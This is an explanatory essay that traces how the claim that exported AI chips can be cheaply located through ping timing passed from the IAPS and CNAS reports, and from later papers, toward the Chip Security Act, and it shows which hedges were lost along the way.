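# How claims about AI chip tracking travel from preprints and think-tank reports into US legislation

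## What is a citation cascade, and how can one be traced into a bill?

A citation cascade is a chain of documents that repeat a claim by citing one another, so that the claim gains credibility without new evidence. A reader of the tenth document sees nine earlier ones making the same claim, though all nine may rely on a single calculation in the first. The claim may still be true, but the number of people who repeat it is a poor guide to how well anyone has tested it.

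Much of the research on distorted citation concerns medicine, and claims about how governments might track AI chips are a newer case. In recent years researchers have proposed ways to locate exported chips, account for computing power and prove what a developer trained a model on. Many of these ideas first appeared in preprints and think-tank reports that no journal had reviewed. Other authors repeated them, campaigners and witnesses brought them to Congress, and some reached bills such as the Chip Security Act, which House members introduced in May 2025.

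Five terms are useful for tracing such a claim. The source paper is the document in which the claim first appears with its reasoning or data. A secondary report is a later report, article or campaign page that repeats the claim from the source paper or from another secondary report. A hop is a step from one document to the next, or from one part of a document to another. A hedge is wording that limits a claim, such as a range, a condition, a "may", or a statement of what the authors did not test. New evidence is data, tests or informed testimony that do not derive from the source paper. A second team's own measurements therefore count as new evidence even if they agree entirely with the first team's, but a footnote citing the first team does not.

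### The proposals and the export controls behind them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls. It can require a company to obtain a licence before selling advanced AI chips abroad. The licence application names the intended user and location, but BIS cannot tell from it whether someone later resold the chips.

Location verification means checking where an exported chip is, using technical signals, inspections or records. In the version that has drawn the most attention, servers at known locations measure how long the chip takes to reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to make location verification a condition of export, according to the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI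 laws and proposals (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025).

Compute tracking means recording who holds AI chips or how much computation they use. Its tools are registries, reports and thresholds (amounts of computation above which some duty begins). The chip bill includes a modest form of tracking that allows the Secretary to keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each.

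Training attestation is technical proof of how a developer trained a model, such as how much computation or what data they used. It would help enforce rules about what buyers may do with chips, while location verification helps enforce rules about who may have chips and where. The nearest term in the chip bill is workload verification, which means checking what a chip is computing. The Secretary would have to study workload verification but not impose it.

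### Preprints and think-tank reports

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before journal review, or instead of it. On arXiv, the server that computer scientists use most, moderators check that a submission is scholarly and in the right subject category, but they do not review its methods or results. A journal editor, by contrast, sends a manuscript to independent specialists, who can ask for changes or advise rejection.

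Think tanks are research organisations that write for policymakers, and each sets its own review rules. At some, colleagues and an editor read the draft. Others also send it to outside experts. Readers seldom see the reviewers' objections, so they cannot easily tell how thoroughly a report was reviewed.

Many think tanks also have close ties to the people they write for. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) describes how ideological think tanks supply politicians with "legislative subsidies", meaning information and support, and how think-tank staff move between government, party and campaign jobs. A claim can therefore pass from a report to a congressional office without anyone citing the report.

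### The parts of a bill

A bill's parts differ in legal force. Findings, near the beginning, state facts, and a sense of Congress provision states opinions, but neither imposes a duty. The operative text is the part that requires or forbids something. In it, "shall" marks a requirement, "may" gives permission, and "may not" forbids. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys draft bills for House members, describes these conventions. Most bills also define their key terms, and courts follow those definitions even where they differ from ordinary usage.

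The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* describes a 1992 case about a law in which Congress gave its sense that states "should" review their laws on mental health patients. A federal appeals court held that the words neither required nor prohibited any action. Findings, which also appear in the opening parts of a law, generally have no independent legal effect either, but a judge may consult them when the operative text is ambiguous or when someone challenges the law's constitutionality.

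Findings matter to a citation cascade because they are the natural place for a factual claim and because specialist drafters do not usually write them. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel considers findings "generally unnecessary" and asks members who want them to submit a draft. Shobe (2019), in *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes*, reports that political staff write them in plain language, and that members may be more likely to read them than any other part of the bill. Findings are also common. Shobe counted findings or statements of purpose in 21% of the 6,680 bills that Congress enacted between 1985 and 2011, and in 63% of the 751 that were twenty pages or longer.

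Bills seldom cite sources for any of this. Shobe quotes a finding from the 2010 health-care law that only six states spent at least half of their Medicaid long-term care money for elderly and disabled people on home and community services. Another finding, from 2009, puts the number of Americans without health insurance at "approximately 45 million". The second figure is hedged, but the quoted text names no source for either. Court decisions are an exception; the health-care law's findings do cite a Supreme Court case.

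A bill can also rely on a claim without stating it. A requirement that every exported chip have location verification presupposes that such verification can be built, whether or not the bill includes a finding to that effect. The Chip Security Act as introduced had no findings, only a sense of Congress section before its definitions and operative text.

### The hops from paper to bill

The route from a source paper to a bill has five characteristic steps. Few claims go through all five, and some go directly from a report to a bill.

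| Hop | What connects the two texts |
|---|---|
| Body of the source paper to its summary | The same authors and the same document, so a reader can compare the passages directly |
| Summary to secondary report | Usually a footnote or a link |
| Report to campaign page or press | A link, a name in the text, or nothing |
| Any of these to testimony and letters | Footnotes in some written statements, seldom anything in spoken answers |
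| All of them to bill text | Shared wording and dates, hardly ever a citation |

The step from a paper's body to its summary deserves the same scrutiny as the other steps, but it is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone else has used the claim. A busy reader may take the claim from the summary alone, and then won't pass on a hedge that appears only in the body.

### Greenberg's study of one medical claim

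The model for this kind of tracing comes from neurology. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces one claim about β amyloid through the medical literature. β amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many specialists had come to believe that muscle fibres also produce it in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and that it injures those fibres. This belief was guiding research and treatment trials.

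Greenberg searched PubMed, the US index of medical literature, and found 766 English-language papers that might bear on the claim. Of these, 242 contained statements about it. Greenberg copied out each statement with the citations given for it, noted which papers contained experimental data on the claim, and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data. The resulting network contained 242 papers and 675 citations, 636 of them supportive.

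It also contained 220,553 supporting citation paths. A path is a chain of citations leading from one paper to another, and the number of paths grows far faster than the number of papers. If a review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review, there are still only four experiments, but there are 14 citations and 54 paths, because each later paper also leads through the review to each experiment.

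Greenberg identified three kinds of distortion. One of them, citation bias, is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Of the ten papers with relevant primary data, four supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it. The supportive four received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same results. Three independent laboratories, whose results were among those neglected, had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in biopsy sections that typically contain thousands of fibres. Other authors omitted these results without rebutting them.

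Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the favoured four, so the bias was against the papers' content rather than a rival group. It may not have been deliberate. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Bishop recalls giving talks on the genetics of children's language disorders for a year or two without mentioning a twin study with contrary findings, despite knowing those findings well and having worked with the study's authors.

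Amplification occurs when support for a claim grows because papers cite other papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold. By 2007, the critical view had only 21 citations and 28 paths. Review articles were responsible for most of the amplification. 63% of all paths ran through one review, and 95% ran through four reviews by a single research group. Authors could have avoided this by citing the experiments directly.

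Invention, the making of facts through citation, took several forms. The form closest to the loss of a hedge is what Greenberg calls citation transmutation, in which later papers cite a hypothesis as fact. One experimental paper had proposed that certain β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. Later papers stated flatly that the deposits precede the visible damage to the fibres, and cited that paper as support. Greenberg found 27 papers with some version of this point about timing. Of the 37 supporting citations, nine led to papers that contained no statement about timing.

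Another form, citation diversion, changes the meaning of the cited work. One laboratory found neither β amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and found them in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited these results as confirming the claim, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supporting paths. Greenberg also found what he calls back door invention, in which authors cite short conference abstracts as though they were full, peer-reviewed papers. A policy writer who cites a preprint as "published research" makes much the same mistake.

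Greenberg then traced the claim from journal articles into grant proposals, using the Freedom of Information Act to request 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. Greenberg received nine, and eight of them contained citation bias or invention. Only one of their 23 citations to primary data was to critical content. Some applicants used an invented fact directly to justify their proposed work. Nine proposals, apparently the ones closest to the subject, cannot show how common these distortions are in grant proposals generally. They do show the distortions carrying over into documents used to seek a decision from a public body. In that respect, grant proposals resemble bills more than journal articles do.

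Policy documents also cite science selectively. Furnas and colleagues compared two papers on the minimum wage, one from the left-of-centre Urban Institute and one from the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute. Together they cited 62 scientific papers, only one of which appeared in both. Across all the congressional committee documents and ideological think-tank papers in the study, 5 to 6% of the cited science was common to both political sides, compared with the 12 to 13% expected by chance. Differing priorities explain part of the gap, but it persisted when the researchers matched documents by issue.

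A citation trace like Greenberg's does not establish whether a claim is true. Greenberg ran no experiments on muscle and did not try to settle that question. The network shows that people believed the claim more strongly than the evidence justified. When Greenberg simulated a literature in which authors acknowledged the contrary papers as readily as the supportive ones, five of the six neglected papers rose to the same standing as the favoured four, which left the claim in balanced dispute but did not refute it. Journal review also offers little protection against cascades, since this one took place entirely in the indexed medical literature.

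### Tracing a claim step by step

Most of Greenberg's method needs no software. With a few dozen documents, a table with one row for each will do.

1. Fix one claim, narrow enough that a test could settle it. "AI chips can be located" is really several claims: that timing signals can bound a chip's distance from a server, that the method works on chips already in use, that a smuggler could not fool it. An author may have good evidence for one of these and cite it for another.

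2. Collect the documents that state the claim, and those that dispute it. Greenberg could query a single index. No such index covers preprints, campaign pages, letters and bills together, so the search has to go backwards through footnotes, forwards through later citations, and sideways through distinctive phrases and numbers. It will miss more than Greenberg's did.

3. Record the exact wording, the source cited for it, the date, and the part of the document where it stands. Then grade the wording. Greenberg graded statements about timing as hypothesis, likelihood or fact. For a policy claim it is also worth noting whether a range has become a single number and whether a condition has dropped out.

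4. Mark where data enter. Each row either contains a measurement, a test or first-hand testimony, or it contains only a reference to some other row. Follow every reference to its end, because some will lead to documents that do not address the claim.

Exact wording matters because the worst errors leave the reference itself intact. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (2024) separates mistakes in the details of a reference, such as a wrong date, from mistakes about what the cited paper contains, which are harder for people to detect. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, made the second kind of mistake in a summary of Greenberg's own study, published the same month as the study. It identified the right paper but wrongly said that the injured muscles were those of Alzheimer's patients.

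### What a trace can show, and from which records

An explicit citation is the strongest link in a trace, but it can still mislead about how a claim traveled. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* (2026) deals with authors who learn of a paper through an intermediary and then cite only the original. A think-tank author who cites a preprint may have read only someone else's summary of it, in which case the trace will miss the summary.

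Shared wording is weaker evidence. An unusual phrase or an odd number in two texts suggests a connection, but both writers may have taken it from a third source. Dates can rule out a link more easily than they can prove one. For example, a bill from May cannot be based on a report from June unless its drafters saw an early draft of the report.

No combination of these proves that a paper caused a clause. Staff hold briefings that leave no public record. Killion (2021), in an earlier edition of *Understanding Federal Legislation*, notes that representatives of the executive branch and interest groups may also supply legislative language at any stage of a bill. The printed text will not show who wrote it. Sometimes the citation comes after the decision. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of research on congressional offices, describes staff who met far fewer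 obstacles in using science when the office already had a position and wanted support for it. In that case, a sponsor's reference to a report shows what the sponsor found persuasive to quote, but it is poor evidence of where the idea came from.

Public records reduce the uncertainty somewhat, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* (2025) lists the main ones. Congress.gov and GovInfo, two government websites, publish the successive versions of a bill, so a reader can compare them to find the stage at which a phrase was added or a hedge was removed. A bill that Congress has not enacted dies when that Congress ends, so the comparison often has to include a reintroduced bill with a new number. Hearing transcripts include witnesses' prepared statements, which are the most likely place in the official record to find a footnote to a source paper. House committees,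 unlike Senate committees, must write a report explaining any bill they send to the full chamber. Sponsors sometimes explain their reasons in the Congressional Record, the official account of floor proceedings, when they introduce a bill.

Policy-citation databases help trace the steps between the original paper and the bill. Overton, which Furnas and colleagues used, links policy documents to the papers they cite. Their data covered 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks. By matching the references to a second database, they could identify which cited papers were preprints. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, also tracked citations in committee and think-tank documents. Such databases are of little use for bill text, because it contains so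 few references. Members often amend a bill extensively in subcommittee, but transcripts of that stage are usually not widely available.

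## What did the first papers on locating AI chips claim, and how firmly?

The claim that a government could soon locate exported AI chips cheaply comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Brass and Aarne concluded that it "seems both feasible and relatively cheap" to put a purely software-based location check on chips in the near future. They estimated that building such a system and running it for several years would probably cost under $1,000,000.

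Brass and Aarne proposed that owners prove roughly where their chips are, and that regulators look more closely at chips whose owners cannot or will not do so. Their proposal did not include a tracker that a government could switch on without the owner's knowledge.

### Why they chose timing over GPS

Brass and Aarne compared three types of method. A chip could work out its position from GPS satellites and report it, usually to within 3 to 100 metres. It could instead report which cell towers or wifi routers are in range, which in most cities would locate it to within about 50 to 500 metres. People have forged both kinds of report for years, and satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

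The third family is ping-based (or delay-based) location verification, in which servers time a chip's replies. It is much coarser, with a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 km depending on the algorithm, but knowing the country is often enough for export controls. Brass and Aarne preferred it because it is harder to fool and probably needs no new hardware on the chip.

### How ping-based location verification works

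The check relies on a set of landmarks, which are secure servers at known places. In its simplest form it has five steps.

1. The chip maker gives each chip a unique secret key, stored in a protected part of the chip, and adds software that can answer questions from the landmarks.
2. A landmark sends the chip a challenge. The chip uses its key to compute a reply, which proves that this particular chip is answering.
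3. The landmark times the exchange and halves the result to get the one-way time, T.
4. The landmark multiplies T by the speed of light in fibre-optic cable, about 200,000 km per second or 200 km per millisecond (ms). The result is D, the greatest distance at which the chip could be: D = T × 200.
5. The regulator draws a circle of radius D around the landmark and checks whether any restricted country lies inside it. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

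D is an upper limit because a reply can be late for many reasons. Internet traffic seldom travels in a straight line. In an example from Brass and Aarne, a packet sent from Moscow to a server in New York covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. Congestion and routing agreements also add delay. In their data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

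### The worked example: Tokyo and Shanghai

Brass and Aarne illustrated the method with two hypothetical chips, using real timings between data centres. In both cases a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka.

The first chip goes to a data centre in central Tokyo. The average one-way time between the two cities is 4.665 ms, so the chip is at most 4.665 ms × 200 km/ms = 933 km from Osaka. Brass and Aarne concluded that the chip could not plausibly be in China. They acknowledged in a footnote that part of North Korea is within that distance, but thought it extremely unlikely that a chip there could reply to Osaka in under 5 ms, because the country is so poorly connected to the internet.

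The second chip is resold to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The one-way time is now 24.24 ms, which puts the limit at 4,848 km. A circle of that radius covers most of China and all of Japan, so the timing fits a smuggled chip in Shanghai as well as it fits an honest owner's chip in Tokyo with a bad connection. Brass and Aarne therefore concluded only that China cannot be ruled out and that someone should investigate.

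So a fast reply can show that a chip is where it is supposed to be, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is somewhere else. The check's usefulness depends on how many correctly located chips reply fast enough.

That number depends on the speed in the formula. The figure of 200 km per ms assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per ms, and no signal can travel faster. Brass and Aarne noted that a regulator could use the vacuum speed to get a limit no adversary could break. The circles would then be 50% wider. In the Tokyo example, 4.665 × 300 gives about 1,400 km, and a circle of that radius around Osaka reaches the Chinese mainland, so the stricter rule would not clear the chip that the example is meant to clear.

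After what they called a moderate amount of experimentation with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought failures of this kind would be common under the vacuum rule, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". They suggested that calibrating the landmarks might reduce the rate, and said a working scheme would need more effort on the problem.

A made-up example shows why the false-alarm rate matters. Suppose ten of every thousand exported chips are in a restricted country, and all ten fail the check, but so do half of the other 990. Investigators would have 505 suspicious chips, of which about 2% were smuggled. Clearing the other 495 would be useful, but the check would not show which of the 505 were smuggled. A closer landmark would help, but Brass and Aarne assumed for their exercise that there was none in Tokyo.

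### Two problems with different levels of confidence

Brass and Aarne divided the task into two problems, and their confidence differs sharply between them.

Brass and Aarne wrote that the General Geolocation Problem still had "several unresolved issues". The problem is to locate any chip anywhere, without knowing beforehand where it might be. A solution would let regulators confirm that a chip was at its registered address, notice when someone had moved it, or find a large undeclared cluster. Finding a cluster would require precision of a few kilometres. The best recent algorithm Brass and Aarne cited had a median error below 10 km, but only with landmarks in excellent positions.

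The Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem is the narrower task of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. It doesn't require distinguishing Lyon from Marseille, so the algorithm can be simpler and an adversary has fewer ways to interfere. Brass and Aarne wrote that a solution was "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible" and could be an invaluable tool for enforcement.

Even the narrow version needs the most landmarks near the countries of greatest concern, because it can clear a chip only if the limit D is smaller than the distance to the nearest restricted place. A few landmarks each would probably suffice for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, a single landmark might cover only one metropolitan area. Brass and Aarne initially estimated that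 covering the whole world would take several dozen landmarks at most.

Their confidence also varies with the adversary. They used three classes:

- **Minimally adversarial** actors spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid discovery. The example is a US technology company.
- **Covertly adversarial** actors will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden, as a shell company might.
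- **Openly adversarial** actors, such as a hostile state, spend heavily and do not mind if others find out.

Brass and Aarne thought that even an imperfect check would deter the first group and probably the second. They expected it to raise costs for the third group and catch an occasional mistake. They accepted that the features were "likely to be circumventable by motivated and sophisticated adversaries".

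They argued for going ahead anyway because an imperfect check is better than none. They compared it to an email spam filter, which stops most crude attempts and misses some careful ones. A central register of chips, an idea they took from two 2023 preprints, one by Shavit and one by Baker, would make cheating at scale even harder because each chip's location would have to match a declared address.

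The comparison with spam is reasonable, but the classes of actor weaken it somewhat. Brass and Aarne's table lists domestic regulation as the typical use against minimally adversarial actors. It puts export control enforcement in the other two classes, which require "exceptionally secure" or "provably secure" software or hardware. Brass and Aarne were most confident against minimally adversarial actors, but export controls mainly need to stop smugglers, who have a strong motive to cheat because the chips are valuable.

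### What the cost estimate covers

The figure of under $1,000,000 rests on a footnote near the end of the report. Brass and Aarne estimated that each landmark would cost about $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data centre fees and maintenance. They called these estimates "extremely tentative back-of-the-napkin calculations".

At the footnote's prices, 36 landmarks would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years, and between $414,000 and about $1.28 million over five. The headline figure therefore holds for most plausible combinations of servers and years, but not all.

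The footnote's cost estimate covers only the servers. It leaves out writing and securing the software on the chips, issuing and protecting the keys, and employing staff to follow up failed checks. Brass and Aarne expected the landmarks to be the most expensive and complicated part, but they did not estimate the cost of the other parts.

An error in the cost estimate would probably matter less than an error about feasibility. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, so a location system costing several times the estimate would still be a small part of the agency's budget. How well the check works and how many false alarms BIS staff would have to pursue are larger unknowns.

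### What evidence Brass and Aarne had

The first papers used two kinds of evidence. The first was public ping data between data centres, supplied by the company WonderNetwork. These are real measurements of the networks that a location check would use, and they support the arithmetic in the Tokyo and Shanghai example. They were also the main evidence that success would not be easy, because the warning about frequent failures was based on them.

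The second was earlier research on locating data and devices over the internet. Much of it came from cloud computing, where customers want to know that a storage company has not moved their files abroad to save money. Brass and Aarne pointed out that such a company is only minimally adversarial, and that most of this research did not deal with deliberate deception. It was therefore a better guide to how accurate location methods are in ordinary use than to how well they resist smugglers.

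Brass and Aarne did not test the method on an AI chip, so their report has no results from installing the software, exchanging keys with a landmark or measuring how long a chip takes to compute its reply. They relied on published descriptions of existing chips' security features to judge whether the chips could do these things. They noted, for example, that Nvidia's H100 has a trusted execution environment, a protected area for running code and holding secrets, which "could likely be used to implement location attestation". That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it is a prediction. Two years later, Avellar and Grunewald rated the method highly for effectiveness but classed it as "Novel", meaning that nobody was yet using it to verify export controls.

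Brass and Aarne close with a list of unresolved questions, including who would run the checks, what legal obstacles might arise, how to prevent misuse that violates civil liberties, and how exactly the cryptography would work. The list also includes the number and positions of the landmarks, on which the cost estimate depends.

### The first hop: from the body to the summary

The report opens with a one-page executive summary, followed by a longer detailed summary. Both include the same sentence calling the paper an "initial introduction" to the subject. In the detailed summary, the next sentence adds the caveat that open questions remain "before a solution of this nature is viable". The executive summary omits this sentence and goes straight to the main finding.

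IAPS also published a web page for the report, with a text close to the executive summary. The hedges survive unevenly across the three levels:

| Hedge | IAPS web page | Executive summary | Detailed summary or body |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution only "seems" feasible and cheap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The paper is an "initial introduction" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timing is much less precise than GPS | No | Yes | Yes |
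| Open questions come before a viable system | No | No | Yes |
| Locating any chip anywhere is still unsolved | No | No | Yes |
| Sophisticated adversaries can probably defeat the check | No | No | Yes |
| Honestly placed chips may often fail it | No | No | Yes |
| The cost is a very rough calculation | No | No | Yes, in a footnote |

The short versions keep two signs of caution, "seems" and the "likely" in front of the cost. These words show that the authors were less than certain, but the short versions leave out what was uncertain: which problem, against whom, and with how many false alarms. A congressional aide who read only the executive summary could not learn that the authors had separated a hard problem from an easier one, because that distinction first appears on the following page.

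The two summaries also differ in emphasis on resistance to cheating. The executive summary describes the method as difficult to falsify compared with GPS. The detailed summary makes a similar comparison but adds that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate the results. Both statements are accurate, since GPS is easy to falsify.

Brass and Aarne wrote in their final section that their findings "clearly indicate that it seems" feasible and cheap. Combining "clearly indicate" with "seems" may have made the remaining hedge easier to drop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) began a quotation just after "seems", and so reported Brass and Aarne as concluding that the solutions "are" feasible and relatively cheap.

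### *Secure, Governable Chips*

Aarne had already co-written a broader report on chip security, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), with Fist and Withers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, released it in January 2024, in collaboration with IAPS according to CNAS's announcement (2024). The report covers on-chip governance, meaning security features in a chip or its associated hardware that would let a regulator check or limit how people use the chip.

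The CNAS report's executive summary does not mention location checks, but Brass and Aarne referred their readers to the report's discussion of them. A LessWrong post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* (2024), describes the CNAS version. The regulator accepts a round trip between the server and the chip only if it takes no longer than light in a vacuum would take to travel from the chip's declared location to the nearest forbidden territory and back. For a chip 900 km from the border, the limit is 6 ms. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the server has to be much closer to the chip than the border is. If the network takes 0.03 ms to cover a kilometre, six times as long as light in fibre, the server must be within 100 km of the chip.

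The post then applied the arithmetic to public timings from Microsoft's cloud service. The median round trip between two of its data centre regions in South Korea was 10 ms, which would place a chip within 1,000 km of the server at fibre speed, or 1,500 km at vacuum speed. China is only about 390 km from Seoul across the Yellow Sea, so a server in Seoul would need a reply within 3.9 ms at fibre speed, or 2.6 ms at vacuum speed, to rule out the chip being in China. A chip that really was in South Korea could therefore fail the test by a wide margin.

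These were desk exercises on a handful of connections, and again nobody tested a chip. They still add a little new evidence, because the writer used different data from Brass and Aarne's and met the same difficulty. The writer calls the failures false positives and Brass and Aarne call them false negatives, but both terms here refer to an honest owner's chip not passing.

On security, the CNAS report is firmer than the IAPS summary. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote that many of the necessary features already exist on commercial chips, but that these "need to be hardened" before anyone depends on them against people trying to defeat them, as regulators would when enforcing export controls. Manufacturers had not typically designed the features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. They estimated that adequate hardware security could take leading firms as little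 as 18 months of technical work, or up to four years.

They also asked for the mechanisms to be tested before anyone relied on them in the hardest settings. They recommended a staged rollout, starting with software updates for chips exported to places where diversion was likely. Meanwhile, the government would recruit outsiders to attack the features and pay for the flaws they found.

The IAPS claim depends on the chip keeping its key secret, because otherwise a timed reply could come from a different chip. Brass and Aarne assumed the key would stay secret and cited the CNAS report for the research behind that assumption. An early software check could therefore be feasible in the near future, as they said, while a check that could withstand a determined smuggler might need years of hardware work. "Pure-software" in the IAPS summary describes what a company would have to add to the chip, not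 whether the underlying hardware is already secure enough.

### An open problem in the same year

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues posted in July 2024, catalogues technical questions that researchers would need to answer to support AI rules. It treats chip location as one of these open questions. A revised version passed peer review in 2025, and its question 49 is "How can the location of AI hardware be verified?"

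The accompanying entry states that accurately detecting a chip's location "remains an open challenge". It cites both the CNAS and the IAPS reports for an approach that researchers "could" try, which is to time the replies between a chip and a network of trusted servers. It then lists three others: giving a group of chips a computation too large to finish in time unless they are all in one place, having chips verify one another's identities, and having inspectors visit the data centre.

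A second open problem in the catalogue is how to design chip IDs that are hard to forge. Reuel and colleagues noted that the security and practicality of the candidates were still uncertain. Ping-based verification needs such IDs before it can begin, because without them the landmark may be timing the wrong device. Reuel and colleagues made "no claims about the feasibility of developing solutions" to any of the problems in the catalogue.

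Brass and Aarne's description of a technique that "seems both feasible and relatively cheap" is mostly compatible with the catalogue's description of an open challenge, because the two refer to different problems. The general problem is locating a chip accurately, which Brass and Aarne also considered unresolved. They were optimistic about showing that a chip is outside a restricted country, though even there they expected determined adversaries to get through. However, someone who read only the executive summary would see a real contradiction with the catalogue.

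The difference in tone probably has more to do with each document's purpose than with who wrote it. A catalogue of research questions naturally emphasises unsolved problems, whereas a think-tank report has to give policymakers something they could do. Disagreement between rival groups does not explain the difference either, since Aarne is a co-author of all three documents and Fist of two. The catalogue's wording may not be Aarne's, however, because it has 33 authors and a note that being listed does not imply agreement with everything in it.

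## How did the claim that chips can be located reach Congress?

Brass and Aarne wrote in May 2024 that a location check "seems both feasible and relatively cheap". Campaigners for the Chip Security Act later called the same technique "proven technology". Other documents came between these two statements: a second think tank's working paper, a strategy paper with a famous co-author, an unsigned implementation plan, several news articles and a paper from a company that sells location services. Few of them contain new evidence. The main additions are published measurements of ordinary internet connections and a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chip, and these support only part of the campaigners' claim.

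### A CNAS working paper, December 2024

CNAS published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, seven months after the IAPS report. Fist had written *Secure, Governable Chips* with Aarne, Burga worked on the new paper as an IAPS fellow, and all three thanked Aarne for feedback. So they probably knew the caveats well, but they were writing a primer for policymakers unfamiliar with them.

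The paper is about hardware-enabled mechanisms, its term for the on-chip features in the earlier CNAS report. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri advised policymakers to look for mechanisms that are "implementable immediately (such as country-level location verification)" and to fund research on the rest. In an appendix, they quoted Brass and Aarne's phrase in full, including the word "seems", and footnoted it. They also repeated the estimate of less than $1 million but left out the warning that it was a back-of-the-napkin calculation.

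CNAS warned that existing mechanisms "must be significantly hardened to defend against well-resourced attackers", and that some of the authors' favoured ideas "may turn out to be ineffective or counterproductive". But these warnings cover hardware mechanisms in general, and location verification was the paper's example of something ready now, so a reader could easily have thought the warnings didn't apply to it.

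The paper adds that an early-access Nvidia tool, which lets software check that nobody has compromised an H100, "could already" contain the core function. It also distinguishes two designs in an endnote. In the easier one, servers time the chip, which only has to sign its reply. In the harder one, the chip times the servers and slows itself down if it cannot prove that it is outside a restricted region. The second design needs far better hardware security because the owner has physical control of the chip that does the measuring.

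Congress was already interested in on-chip export controls but was still asking whether they could work. CNAS noted that in July 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill directing the Commerce Department to report on "the feasibility of future steps" for such controls. Ten months later, the Chip Security Act proposed to make location verification mandatory.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025

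The claim next appeared in a paper by better-known writers, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mainly about how states might deter one another from racing to build AI far more capable than people. Chip location takes up one paragraph and one row of a table.

The table sorts problems into "tame" ones, which have clear boundaries and criteria for success, and "wicked" ones, which are open-ended. It lists adding geolocation to AI chips through a firmware upgrade (a change to the low-level software that runs the chip) as tame, and enforcing export controls as wicked. Eight months earlier, Reuel and colleagues had listed locating AI hardware among the field's open technical problems.

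Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a chip "can verify its location within tens to hundreds of kilometers" by measuring signal delays from several landmarks. They thought this was accurate enough to tell whether the chip is in the right country. It would be for a chip in Brazil, but an error of several hundred kilometres would be too large to confirm that a chip in Seoul is in South Korea.

They gave no source for the paragraph, although the next one, on licensing chips remotely, cites a RAND report. They described the harder of the two designs in the CNAS endnote, a chip that works out its own position and shuts down in an unauthorised area, as achievable by firmware update. In their limitations section, they say that such features "are not intended to achieve perfect security" and would only reduce the expected number of smuggled chips. This is a fair caveat about how much the check would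 accomplish, but it leaves the impression that building the check is routine.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls on-chip location checks "technically straightforward" but adds that they "would likely have security vulnerabilities". Both phrases are in the same sentence, so anyone quoting it in full would include the caveat. Scher and Thiergart worried mainly that someone might extract a chip's private key. Hendrycks and colleagues cited a 2024 edition of the report, but for a point about agreements between states.

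### An unsigned implementation plan

A plan from this period has the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, but lists no author, publisher or date. It cites the CNAS paper of December 2024, so it must have been written later. Readers cannot check who wrote it or what interest the writer had in the outcome.

The plan's summary, building on Brass and Aarne, describes ping-based verification as "a practical, implementable solution to strengthen export control enforcement", without their qualifier "seems". But the plan adds more evidence about the method than the better-known documents do.

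That evidence includes interviews with seven academics: Ari Juels, Yuval Shavitt, AbdelRahman Abdou, Katharina Kohls, Nicolas Christin, Yong Liu and Zachary Weinberg. Four of them co-wrote studies that the plan cites, so they were well placed to find mistakes. But the plan includes a warning not to treat it as a statement of the academics' views, and it attributes no particular judgement to any of them. It is unknown whether any of the seven would call the system practical.

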